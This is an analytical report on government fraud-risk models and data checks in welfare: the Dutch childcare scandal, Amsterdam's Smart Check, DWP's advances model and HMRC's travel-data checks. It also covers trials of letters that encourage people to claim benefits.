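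Staff routinely retrieved parents' nationalities, including second nationalities, because they thought a group with a shared background was more likely to be organised. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found two cases in which they selected applicants by nationality. In January 2014 they retrieved data on all 6,047 people with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for childcare benefit. The tip that prompted this concerned 120 to 150 people with false tax deductions for donations, and the official who passed it on suspected that someone was exploiting Ghanaians, not that Ghanaians were organising the fraud. The team itself concluded that any pattern probably had more to do with where people lived than with their nationality. A month later staff retrieved data on all 363 Bulgarian applicants from the previous half-year, because two identity numbers from an old fraud case had become active again.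 They classed 246 of them as risky and decided to send them letters.

By a rough calculation, the model could account for at most a fifth of the 42,000 parents who had come forward as victims by June 2021. At 100 applications a month, it would have sent caseworkers 8,400 between the start of 2013 and the end of 2019. Its share would reach a fifth only if each of those came from a different family and ended in a wrongful demand for repayment. The maximum would be higher if more than 100 applications a month often scored above 0.8.

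Amnesty International, whose report is mainly about the model, calls it a small but important part of the scandal. Gilman's law review article *Code and Consequences* (2026) discusses the Dutch case under the heading "robo-adjudication", alongside Robodebt and a Michigan system that accused over 40,000 people of unemployment fraud without human involvement. The term fits the Michigan system better, because caseworkers made the accusations in the Netherlands.

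Switching off the model but keeping the repayment rule would not have stopped the office's fraud team from ruining families. If the office had kept the model but reclaimed only what parents owed, a high score would have meant a delayed payment and a request for documents. This would still have discriminated against foreign parents, but it would have done much less harm.

### Inquiries, fines and compensation

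A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in late 2020 and reported in December that the parents had suffered unprecedented injustice. It criticised parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The cabinet resigned in January 2021 and admitted that the tax authority had been more likely to investigate parents with foreign or dual nationality. A second parliamentary inquiry, which looked at fraud policy across the benefits system, reported in February 2024. It too found that government, parliament and the courts had failed to protect people.

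The data protection authority found three breaches of privacy law. The benefits office had kept unnecessary records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, and it had used nationality both in the model and in its searches for organised fraud. The authority judged both uses of nationality discriminatory. It fined the finance minister, who had accepted all the findings, €2.75 million (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

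The regulator found insufficient evidence of racial discrimination, reasoning that nationality does not by itself reveal ethnic origin and that the office held no data on ethnicity. Amnesty International calls the use of nationality racial profiling, because European courts treat common nationality as one of the things that define an ethnic group. It also cites officials who referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest". Those families could be Dutch citizens, whom the model's nationality indicator would not have flagged, so the remark is better evidence about the manual searches than about the model.

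In April 2022 the regulator fined the tax authority again, this time €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, according to Holla's *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023), a timeline of privacy penalties. The list had no legal basis, contained some incorrect data and was poorly secured. It included at least 244,000 people, and staff consulted it when preparing risk models and deciding on penalties.

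The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. By June 2021 it had paid 19,000 of the 42,000 who had come forward. Paying all 42,000 the minimum would cost about €1.26 billion, almost 200 times the two fines combined. Amnesty International reported that poor cooperation between authorities, changing political demands and a complicated procedure were delaying the payments, and that some parents would wait years. It also objected that the scheme offered no redress for discrimination. More than 60,000 parents had registered by the time applications closed at the end of 2023. Assessing losses above the minimum has taken much longer than making the first payments.

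The regulator has supervised the tax authority more closely since mid-2024, according to its letter about the use of identity numbers in payments (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *BSN in betalingskenmerken en vorderingsnummers*, 2026). In August 2025 the regulator asked for a plan to test the authority's selection tools, partly against the European limits on fully automated decisions (Ministerie van Financiën, *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie*, 2025). In 2020 it had concluded that the childcare model was not making fully automated decisions, because a caseworker reviewed each high score.

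### Rotterdam's untested model

Rotterdam used a model to rank welfare recipients by their risk of fraud and investigated those with the highest scores. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) date its use from 2018, while the website *rotterdam risk score* gives the period as 2017 to 2021. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *Wired* obtained and tested the model. They found that it used recipients' clothing and fluency in Dutch to score them, and that it singled out single mothers with migrant backgrounds. The city said it had never tested whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

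### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began work on a fraud model in 2021, a year after a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a national system that linked government records to look for fraud. Officials wanted to avoid repeating such failures. The most detailed technical account is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, published with reporting by *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*. According to the Pulitzer Center's version of the story, the city followed emerging best practice and spent a great deal of time and money on the effort. When the journalists requested the code and documents in January 2023, the city complied immediately, and it later ran their tests on its own data.

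The city wanted the model, called Smart Check, to take over the first screening of welfare applications. Staff normally look for mistakes and pass doubtful cases to an investigator, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. Smart Check was supposed to send fewer people to investigators, be right about a larger share of them, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than caseworkers.

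Smart Check used 15 pieces of information to estimate whether an application was "investigation worthy". None was a characteristic protected by discrimination law, but the designers knew that some could still act as proxies for one. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each piece of information. Officials could therefore see what raised or lowered a score, which the tax authority's caseworkers had been unable to do.

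The city could not fix the weaknesses in its training data through better design. The data came from past investigations, so they carried over any prejudice in caseworkers' earlier choices. The city admitted that its staff had applied the label "investigation worthy" subjectively. More than half the cases in the training data had that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of recipients.

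### Which kind of fairness

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. Caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men, but seemed to treat foreign applicants slightly better than Dutch ones.

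The figures that Lighthouse Reports published for the original model can support opposite conclusions. The table converts them to 1,000 applicants in each group.

| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Not worth investigating, by the city's labels | 530 | 403 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all those flagged | 40% | 33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 26% | 44% |

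Flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong, so by that measure the model was biased against Dutch people. But among applicants with nothing to investigate, foreign applicants were much more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones. An agency can make the share flagged and both percentages in the last two rows equal across the groups only if it never flags anyone wrongly or the groups make mistakes equally often.

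The city decided to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged (the second row). It argued that this would spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, whereas the share of flags that were wrong mainly reflected the model's efficiency. The choice is reasonable, but it doesn't fully protect honest applicants. If the city had cut wrong flags among foreign applicants from 177 to 137 and changed nothing else, it would still have flagged 34% of the foreign applicants who were not worth investigating, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

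The developers then reweighted the training data. Among cases labelled as worth investigating, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to non-Western applicants. They did the reverse among cases labelled as not worth investigating. This removed almost all the difference in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants, but widened the gap between full-time parents and people without children, whom the model had already treated differently. Lighthouse Reports argues that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. This overstates the mathematical result, since a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, but the trade-off did occur in Amsterdam.

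The City of Amsterdam told residents in its entry in the national algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. It also said the model was better than a staff member at judging which applications needed investigating.

### The pilot

From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened every incoming application, and the people it flagged faced real investigations. Bias returned in a different form, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than foreign ones, and women 22% more often than men. It mostly led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and it was hardly more likely than caseworkers to find applications worth investigating. In late November 2023, the city announced that it would shelve the project.

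The excess investigations were probably due to the model's threshold. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56, but it had learned from data in which about half the cases were worth investigating. If the true proportion among new applications was 7%, the share that caseworkers flagged, then by Elkan's adjustment for unrepresentative training data, a score of 0.56 means a chance of about 9%. That figure is approximate because the training cases were not a random selection, but it suggests that the city was investigating many people who were very probably honest. Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

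There is no equally good explanation for the reversal of the bias. Three months of applications may have been too few to measure differences between groups reliably, so some of the change could be chance. The applicants may also have differed from those in the earlier test. Because the model had entirely replaced the caseworkers' screening, the city had no caseworker-screened applications from the same months for comparison. Randomly splitting applications between the model and caseworkers would have made the comparison much stronger.

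The published analysis also has gaps. The city could not legally share individual records, so the journalists relied on totals that it calculated for them. When the city reran its work, it could not reproduce the original split between training and test data. The journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, which largely agreed with the city's internal reports.

### Failure or a successful test

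Guo and Geiger (2025), in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, ask whether such programs can ever be fair, and the pilot gives some reason to doubt it. Amsterdam used an explainable model with no openly discriminatory inputs and a correction that had worked in testing, but its results on live cases were still biased and no better than the caseworkers'. Seeing why an explainable model flagged someone does not show officials whether the old investigations it learned from were fair.

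The city's supporters could argue that the tests worked. Officials checked for bias before they used the model on anyone, compared it with their own staff and stopped when it missed its goals. The tax authority used citizenship in its model for years and gave its regulator a false answer about it. Rotterdam never checked for bias. If Amsterdam had tested as little as Rotterdam, it might still be using Smart Check and calling it fair.

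Both views are partly right, but the city's decision to stop is easier to defend than its decision to start the pilot when it did. A cautious team would have recalculated the threshold for ordinary applications beforehand, and could have run the model for a few months without letting it trigger investigations. Instead, people who had done nothing wrong had to hand over bank statements or receive investigators at home while the city found out that its model did not work.

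Stopping the model also had a drawback, because applications went back to the caseworkers, who had wrongly investigated women more often than men. The city knew this only because it had measured the caseworkers' decisions to evaluate the model.

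## Audits of British fraud checks

Amsterdam shelved its model after a three-month trial on live applications. British officials have run two fraud checks for longer, and have published enough about them for outsiders to estimate how often they flag honest people. DWP has scored requests for Universal Credit advances since 2022. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit and has used travel records since 2024 to look for recipients who have moved abroad. Staff make the decisions in both cases, but DWP typically delayed an honest person's advance by a day, while HMRC stopped thousands of eligible families' payments for weeks.

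### How DWP scores a request

A Universal Credit advance can be as large as the claimant's first payment. DWP used to check each person's circumstances at a face-to-face appointment before lending the money. It then let people apply online, and auditors estimated that it received about 100,000 fraudulent claims in the first 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). DWP responded with several controls, including the model.

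The Department for Work and Pensions' transparency record of December 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes a model trained on past claims. Its inputs are characteristics of the claim, and its label is the outcome of earlier requests for advances. Age is the only legally protected characteristic among the inputs, and is included because it can affect the size of an advance. The model estimates the probability of fraud, and DWP pauses the payment of any request that scores above the threshold until a caseworker has reviewed the evidence and approved or refused it. The outcome then becomes part of the training data.

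The Department for Work and Pensions' main evidence about the model is a fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). It counts every flagged request that a caseworker refuses as a correct referral, even if no investigator or court has confirmed the refusal. The labelling problem in American tax audits could therefore arise here too, because wrongful refusals would be used to train the model and would also make it look accurate.

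DWP has a safeguard against this that the Dutch tax authority lacked. Caseworkers do not see the score or know whether the model sent them the request. DWP also gives them a random sample of requests that the model rated low risk, so a referral is not in itself a sign of suspicion. This should stop staff from refusing people merely because the model flagged them. It works less well if nearly all the requests in a caseworker's queue are high-risk, since the caseworker will come to expect fraud. DWP does not publish the proportions of high-risk and low-risk requests.

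### Three times better than what?

The random sample also lets DWP estimate how much fraud the model misses and how much better it performs than random selection. DWP combines the low-risk requests with an equal number of high-risk ones and compares the refusal rate in this mixture with the rate among all requests the model flagged. The model was 2.9 times as effective as random selection in 2024-25 by this method.

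That figure cannot come from an unweighted half-and-half mixture. If caseworkers refuse a share h of flagged requests and a share l of the others, they refuse (h + l) / 2 of the mixture. This is at least h / 2, so the model could appear at most twice as good. DWP presumably weighted the two halves to match their real proportions, which would be correct, but it doesn't say so in its description.

Even if the figure of 2.9 is sound, it doesn't show how many flagged people are honest. DWP told MPs that caseworkers had refused about 7,000 flagged requests in three years, but not how many requests the model had flagged. Its estimates of fraud and error allow a rough guess. In 2024-25 it lent £0.8 billion in advances, and thinks it lost between nothing and £60 million (7.5%) to fraud and error. If 7.5% of requests would fail a caseworker's review, and the model is 2.9 times better than chance,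 about 22% of the requests it flagged would fail. The true share could be higher, since DWP's range leaves out the fraud its controls stopped, or lower, since £60 million is the most it thinks it lost. But the model probably flags several honest people for each dishonest one.

The refusals saved £4.4 million over the three years, or about £630 each. If one flag in five is correct and a review takes £50 of staff time, stopping one fraud requires five reviews, costing £250, and delays four honest people. The check is worthwhile if the delay does less than about £95 of harm to each of them. A day's wait probably does less harm than that to most people, though perhaps not to someone who has run out of food.

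DWP cannot say whether the savings exceed the cost of building and running the model, because it does not separate that cost from its other spending on data analysis. Its permanent secretary, Peter Schofield, told MPs that improvements to DWP's controls as a whole had prevented much more fraud than the model caught directly. He is probably right, but that means the model accounts for only a small part of the success DWP describes.

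The one-day delay is a median. Claimants typically received the advance on the day they asked for it if no fraud control flagged them, and the next day if the model flagged them and a caseworker approved the advance. Other fraud controls caused the same delay. Up to half of the approved group may have waited longer than a day, and the figure leaves out honest people whom a caseworker wrongly refused. They can apply again, and the refusal does not decide their Universal Credit claim, but DWP counts them in its statistics as frauds that the model correctly found.

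### Age and nationality

DWP compares groups of claimants using two ratios. "Risking disparity" is the share of a group's requests that the model flags, divided by the same share for a comparison group. "Outcome disparity" is the share of a group's flags that a caseworker confirms by refusing the request, divided by the comparison group's share, so it compares the model's precision for the two groups. For both measures, the comparison group is the one with the most requests. DWP calls a difference notable if the ratio is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

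| Group | Compared with | Risking disparity | Outcome disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Not UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
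| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

People over 66 can get Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances, such as through a younger partner. They made up 0.1% of the data, so the figure of 49 is unreliable. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more troubling, because the model flagged them nearly three times as often as the comparison group and its flags were correct only slightly more than half as often. DWP conceded that for older claimants the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect".

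Suppose the model flags 10 of every 1,000 requests in the comparison group, 2 correctly and 8 wrongly. The ratios then imply that it flags 28 of every 1,000 requests from people aged 55 to 65, about 3 correctly and 25 wrongly. With UK nationals as the comparison group, it flags 23 of every 1,000 requests from foreign nationals, about 4 correctly and 18 or 19 wrongly.

Flags on foreign nationals are therefore as accurate as flags on UK nationals, but an honest foreign national is more than twice as likely as an honest UK national to be flagged. Amsterdam had the same conflict between two reasonable measures of fairness. DWP said the nationality result warranted retraining, even though the flags were equally accurate.

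DWP considers a result good if the two disparities move in the same direction, reasoning that a group with more fraudulent requests should have more flags. It adds that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a disparity does not mean that the real members of a group are more dishonest. But checking only the direction can hide a problem. DWP judged the result for couples to be good because both ratios were below 1, even though the model flagged couples almost as often as single people and was right about them only a quarter as often. By the standard that DWP applied to older claimants, the model should have flagged far fewer couples.

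The assessment covers only age, one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects. DWP takes age from the date of birth on the claim, but for ethnicity, disability and the rest it would need answers to an optional questionnaire. It analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of the group has answered, and too few of the people flagged by the model had done so. The rule protects against misleading results from a small, unrepresentative group, but it leaves the most serious questions about discrimination unanswered. DWP could try estimating ethnicity from names and neighbourhoods, as American researchers did with the race of taxpayers, or ask a sample of flagged claimants directly. Amnesty International therefore went a little too far when it warned MPs, in a submission quoted by Trendall, that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

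### The critics and DWP's reply

DWP carried out a fairness analysis early in 2024 but did not publish it, reporting only that it raised no immediate concerns. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, had told Parliament's Committee of Public Accounts that the system discriminated against older people, disabled people and some nationalities. The charity says DWP admitted to the committee that the pilot version "did not work very well at first". DWP published the full assessment in July 2025.

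In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch objects that DWP scores almost a million requests a year with a biased model and went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret. The group wants DWP to stop using any model with unexplained disparities. DWP replies that a person always makes the final decision, that the model is three times better at identifying fraud risk, and that demanding proof from every applicant would burden far more honest people.

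The published figures support the critics on age and nationality. They do not support the charge of bias against ill people, at least in 2024-25, when the model flagged claimants who reported an illness about a third as often as others. Reporting an illness is not the same as being disabled in law, so whether the model is biased against disabled people remains an open question. DWP is right that random checks would be worse than the model. But pausing the model while its developers corrected the faults DWP has acknowledged would be cheap, forgoing around £1.5 million a year in savings, less the running costs.

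DWP withholds 17 items from its transparency record on the ground that they could help fraudsters. These include which features raise a score, which might well help a fraudster, and the number of requests the model handles, which seems much less likely to. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that people have no formal way to appeal against a decision to withhold such items, whereas they can appeal if DWP refuses a freedom of information request.

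DWP promised to retrain the model and measure the disparities again. In April 2026 Trendall reported that the department planned to give details in an "effectiveness assessment" later that year.

### A model for choosing reviews

DWP is also testing an AI model that identifies Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The article reports that the model will only help select cases and that staff will make all decisions. Until now, DWP has picked cases at random or with simple rules that look for signs of error.

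The rules have worked less well as the programme has grown. The National Audit Office found that reviewers judged claims incorrect in 32% of the 25,000 reviews they completed in 2022-23, and in 20% of the 924,000 they completed in 2024-25. Some decline is likely whenever an agency reviews claims further down a ranked list. A better ranking might reverse part of the decline and spare some people with correct claims a review.

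The test is consistent with Lilian Greenwood's answer to the UK Parliament on 22 October 2026 that no model refers claims "directly" for fraud investigation. Once DWP has selected a claim for review, an agent asks the claimant for evidence through their online account, and the claimant has two weeks to send it. The agent then interviews them by phone. The case goes to the counter-fraud team only if the agent suspects fraud. As with advances, the model influences whom an official examines first.

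The MP Ben Spencer had asked how many claims such models had referred each year since 2023, how many of those referrals DWP had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. Greenwood gave no figures, although DWP had published relative rates for the advances model 15 months earlier. An answer that covered referrals to caseworkers would have been more useful to Parliament.

A review can be hard on the claimant even when no investigator is involved. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol whose GP had warned DWP that she was a suicide risk. A review that began in August 2024 ended in July 2025 with a demand for nearly £2,000. DWP started another within three months, although it is supposed to wait at least six. It apologised, resumed that review in March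 2026, and opened a third in November, less than six months after the second had finished. The Independent Case Examiner, who handles complaints that DWP has not resolved, upheld two complaints from her. DWP apologised again and told her that she would face no more reviews.

Hers is a single case, and there is no sign that an AI model selected her claim, but it illustrates a risk in training one. The first review covered her lodger's rent and the service charges on her flat, and the examiner found that DWP had given her wrong advice about the charges. If developers used past reviews as training data, hers would probably count as a success, and the model would learn to select people like her.

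Reviews can also reveal that DWP is paying someone too little, as the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains to claimants. But because DWP judges the programme mainly by its savings, a model that became good at finding underpaid people would look like a failure. The first empirical study of the reviews, *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), draws on interviews with 22 claimants.

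### Travel records and Child Benefit

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. The rate in 2026-27 is £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each additional child. A parent who claims for a newborn may have no further contact with HMRC until the child is 16, so payments can continue for years if the family moves abroad without telling HMRC.

The Home Office holds passenger details that airlines send before each flight. HMRC gained access to them under a law that requires departments to pilot such data-sharing first. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) is the main account of what followed. In 2024 HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office returned the names of those who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

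Both departments knew the records were unreliable. The airline data included passengers who had cancelled or missed their flights, and left out journeys by train and ferry. If Ruth Carey, who still works in the shop, flew to Paris for a weekend with her son and came home by train, the records would show her leaving Britain but not returning. But HMRC also receives her employer's monthly pay reports, and anyone who checked them would see that she had been at work ever since.

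In the pilot, experienced staff checked payroll records and removed 527 people, about 13% of those they considered, because the records showed they were working in Britain. HMRC then opened enquiries into the other 3,656, suspending their payments at once and asking for proof of residence. It found 61% of them ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks. HMRC took this higher rate as support for suspending payments immediately, and estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments.

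### What HMRC changed in 2025

HMRC expanded the exercise in August 2025 and had opened 23,794 enquiries by the end of October. It had planned to use experienced staff, but they were not available in time, so it hired temporary workers. Managers thought the payroll check was too complicated for these workers and moved it to the end of the process, so HMRC would now stop a family's payments before checking the parents' employment.

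Staff agreed this at a workshop in May 2025, along with a new letter for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area. The letter had 14 pages and 73 questions, compared with 5 pages and 14 questions in the pilot's form. HMRC wanted more information because some people who move to Europe keep their entitlement under the Brexit withdrawal agreement. But it sent the letter, without testing it, to everyone who had travelled to those countries, probably most of the claimants involved. Families had a month to find bank statements, travel tickets, a letter from the child's school and a summary from their doctor.

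The last change, which was unplanned, was a longer search period. The pilot had searched the previous 12 months of travel, but the data for the expanded exercise covered five years. HMRC noticed this only after the exercise had begun. The longer period brought in old trips, including some that parents had taken before the child was born.

The weakness of the data was clearest in Northern Ireland. People there can fly out of Belfast, return through Dublin and drive home across a border where nobody records them. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, and 744 of them, or 90%, turned out to be eligible.

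Like DWP, HMRC says it made no automated decisions. A member of staff decided each suspension, but they had little more to go on than a match with a flight record, because HMRC had removed the check that would have cleared thousands of people. Human review protected claimants far less at HMRC than at DWP, because HMRC's staff stopped payments before asking for evidence, while DWP's caseworkers see the evidence before they refuse a request.

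HMRC's internal auditors later found that no senior official had overall responsibility and that nobody had formally assessed the risks of the changes. The board that approves data-sharing between departments had endorsed the exercise based on the pilot. HMRC did not tell the board about the changes, and the rules did not require it to.

### Comparing the pilot with the rollout

The National Audit Office compared the two stages by counting everyone HMRC considered after the simplest exclusions, such as claimants who had died. The figures are from April 2026.

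| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The timing of HMRC's payroll check mattered most for claimants. In the pilot, HMRC made the check before suspending payments, and 1,411 of the suspended families (39%) were eligible. In the rollout, it made the check afterwards, and 14,156 of the suspended families (59%) were eligible.

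Moving the check explains only about half of the fall in precision. If HMRC had cleared the 5,327 people beforehand, it would have suspended 18,467 claims and found 49% of them ineligible, compared with 61% in the pilot. The unplanned five-year search is one likely reason for the rest of the fall.

Another possible reason for the lower rate is that HMRC changed its standard of proof. When complaints mounted in October, it let people confirm by phone, without documents, that they lived in Britain. HMRC attributes the lower rate to this change, and the auditors agree that it probably made eligibility easier to establish. HMRC also brought back the payroll check in a simpler form that gave claimants the benefit of the doubt. Some people who counted as eligible in the rollout might have counted as ineligible in the pilot.

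The pilot's figure could be too high because HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, and some of them may be eligible people who missed a letter or could not find the documents. Not replying is better evidence of ineligibility here than it was in Robodebt, since someone who has moved abroad is less likely to answer a letter sent to their old British address. But it is not proof, and the published totals do not separate people who failed to reply from people whose own evidence showed that they had left.

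### Why the early figures looked so different

An early public figure showed that 72% of the people investigated were legitimate claimants, and a later one showed that 40% were not. Both were accurate when HMRC calculated them, but the early figure left out cases that were still open. A monthly table that HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), sent to Parliament's Treasury Committee shows that HMRC had closed 18,100 cases by the end of January 2026 and found 13,100 of them, or 72%, eligible. Another 5,700 were still open, and most of those ended in a finding of ineligibility. A month later, 41% of closed cases were ineligible.

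Eligible families' cases closed sooner because a payslip or a phone call could settle them. HMRC took longer over people who had not replied or whose evidence was unclear. At the end of December only 8% of closed cases were ineligible, which was even more misleading than the January figure. The rate later rose, then edged down to 39% because some people asked HMRC to reconsider and succeeded. By 27 July HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 people as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible, with about 100 cases still open.

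### Savings, compensation and the redesign

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, compared with the £128 million it had expected for the year. The estimated saving is around £6,300 for each ineligible claim, or more than two and a half years of payments for a family with two children. It therefore presumably includes past overpayments or future payments that HMRC expects to avoid, as well as payments avoided that year. HMRC has yet to publish a revised cost, which will have to include the extra work of correcting the process. It handled more than 22,500 calls from the people affected.

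By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. HMRC cites this and the low number of complaints as signs that claimants' experience was not so bad, but the evidence is weak. HMRC offered compensation only to people who could show financial loss or distress, and fewer than one in 250 of the eligible families who lost payments received any. Some families told journalists about a sudden loss of income and the strain of proving where they lived. HMRC repaid the missing benefit to eligible families, but it cannot say how long they waited on average. During the exercise it tracked how many claims were ineligible and how much money it was saving, but did not directly measure how eligible families were faring.

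The redesigned process began in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week. Staff check payroll records first. The travel data include ferries and the Channel Tunnel. HMRC excludes Northern Irish claimants who travelled to the Republic of Ireland, and children born after the absence. HMRC no longer stops payments when it sends the first letter, but gives claimants at least a month to reply before suspending payment and another month before making a final decision. The initial form is six or seven pages, and claimants can send documents online and no longer need letters from a school or doctor.

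A slower process gives people who have left the country some extra weeks of benefit. If a family with two children is claiming falsely, a month's delay costs HMRC about £195. An honest family avoids losing the same sum at short notice and worrying about getting it back. HMRC has therefore given up fairly little money to reduce the harm of its errors.

Early results are encouraging. Marks told the committee that by 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new process and closed about 650, finding the family ineligible in nearly half of the closed cases. If eligible families' cases are again the first to close, the final share found ineligible will be higher. HMRC has since moved from the closely supervised trial to normal operation.

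HMRC now expects to save less than the roughly £350 million it forecast for the five years to 2029-30, and is working with the Home Office to make up some of the difference. One proposal is to search a longer period of travel, as HMRC did by accident in 2025, but with checks to exclude absences that predate the claim and to avoid investigating anyone twice for the same trip. DWP is considering whether to use the travel records for the benefits it administers.

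## Trials of letters, messages and help with claiming

HMRC's pilot and rollout were hard to compare because staff had changed several things at once. An agency that writes to people about unclaimed money can avoid this problem by choosing at random who gets a letter. If it writes to a random half of the people and checks both halves some months later, any difference in take-up beyond chance is the effect of the letter. Random choice is also easier to defend for letters than for fraud checks, because people who don't get a letter are no worse off than before.

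### Older people missing food aid

Pennsylvania's human services department had a list of people aged 60 and over who received Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, but not SNAP, the food benefit. They were likely to be eligible for SNAP because the two programmes have similar income limits. In a 2016 trial, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo randomly split about 30,000 of these people into three equal groups (*Take-up and Targeting*, 2019).

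One group got no contact. The head of the department wrote to a second group to tell them that they might qualify and to give them a state phone number. Those who had not called after eight weeks got a postcard. The third group got almost identical mail, but with the phone number of Benefits Data Trust, a non-profit. Its staff filled in the application over the phone, advised on documents and dealt with the state's follow-up questions. They spent an average of 47 minutes on the phone with each caller who went on to apply.

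Within nine months, 6% of the people who were not contacted had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got only information and 18% of those who were also offered help. In both groups that received letters, about 30% of people called, so the offer of help did not attract more callers. But about 45% of callers enrolled with help, compared with 23% without it. After 23 months the group without contact had closed only about a tenth of the gap, which suggests that most of the extra enrolments came from people who would not otherwise have applied.

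The cost of each additional enrolment is

cost per additional enrolment = cost per person contacted ÷ (enrolment with contact − enrolment without)

The letter and postcard cost about $1 per person, so each additional enrolment cost $1 ÷ (0.11 − 0.06) = $20. With help, the cost was about $7 per person on the mailing list, or $7 ÷ (0.18 − 0.06) = $58 per additional enrolment, which the researchers round to $60. Dividing $1 by 0.11 would give only $9, because the 11% includes the 6% who enrol anyway.

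The $58 is an average of cheap enrolments that a letter alone would have produced and more expensive ones that required help. Adding help raised the cost by $6 per person and enrolment by 7 percentage points, so each extra enrolment cost about $86. A state with a fixed budget would enrol more people by spending it on letters alone, as long as it had likely candidates left to write to. After that, the next step would be to pay for help.

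### Letters about a tax credit

The IRS got larger responses from people who had already done most of the paperwork. For *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, Bhargava and Manoli (2015) worked with the IRS on letters to 35,050 Californians who had filed a 2009 tax return and appeared eligible for the EITC, but had not claimed it even after a first reminder. They were missing an average of about $500 each. To claim it, they only had to sign a one-page worksheet and post it in a stamped envelope.

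The researchers varied the letters at random. Of the people sent the standard version, 14% claimed. A simpler design or a shorter worksheet raised this to 23%, and a simple letter with the range of possible payments in its headline raised it to 31%. Letters that tried to reduce stigma, or to reassure people about the time the form took and the penalties for mistakes, made no difference. Everyone was sent a letter, so the trial did not measure how many would have claimed without one. A clearer letter costs no more to post than a confusing one, so the increase of 17 percentage points cost almost nothing.

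Linos, Prohofsky and colleagues (2022), in *Can Nudges Increase Take-Up of the EITC?*, ran six experiments with one million observations to try to raise take-up of the same credit. They varied the content, design, sender and type of message, but found no evidence that any message made households more likely to file a tax return or claim the credit. They concluded that light-touch outreach cannot overcome the obstacles facing low-income households that do not file.

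The two results are compatible. Bhargava and Manoli estimate that people who file tax returns make up only about 35% of those who miss out on the credit. If the IRS sent the best letters from their trial to all of these filers, the share of eligible people who do not claim would fall from 25% to 22%.

### Four experiments in California

During the pandemic, the federal government automatically paid stimulus money and a larger Child Tax Credit to people who had recently filed a tax return. Many of the poorest families had not filed because they earned too little to have to, and an average household with children could miss more than $3,000. To find these families, California's social services department compared its lists of people receiving food or cash aid with state tax records. Linos, Lasky-Fink and colleagues used the lists for four experiments with 542,804 households, reported in *Interventions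 to Bolster Benefits Take-Up* (2025).

| Contact | Households | Filed without this contact | Filed with it | Cost per additional return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded phone message | 144,125 | 0.09% | 0.23% | $26 |
| Email | 47,693 | 0.44% | 2.38% | $0.15 |
| Two text messages | 292,984 | 68.9% | 69.4% | $4 |
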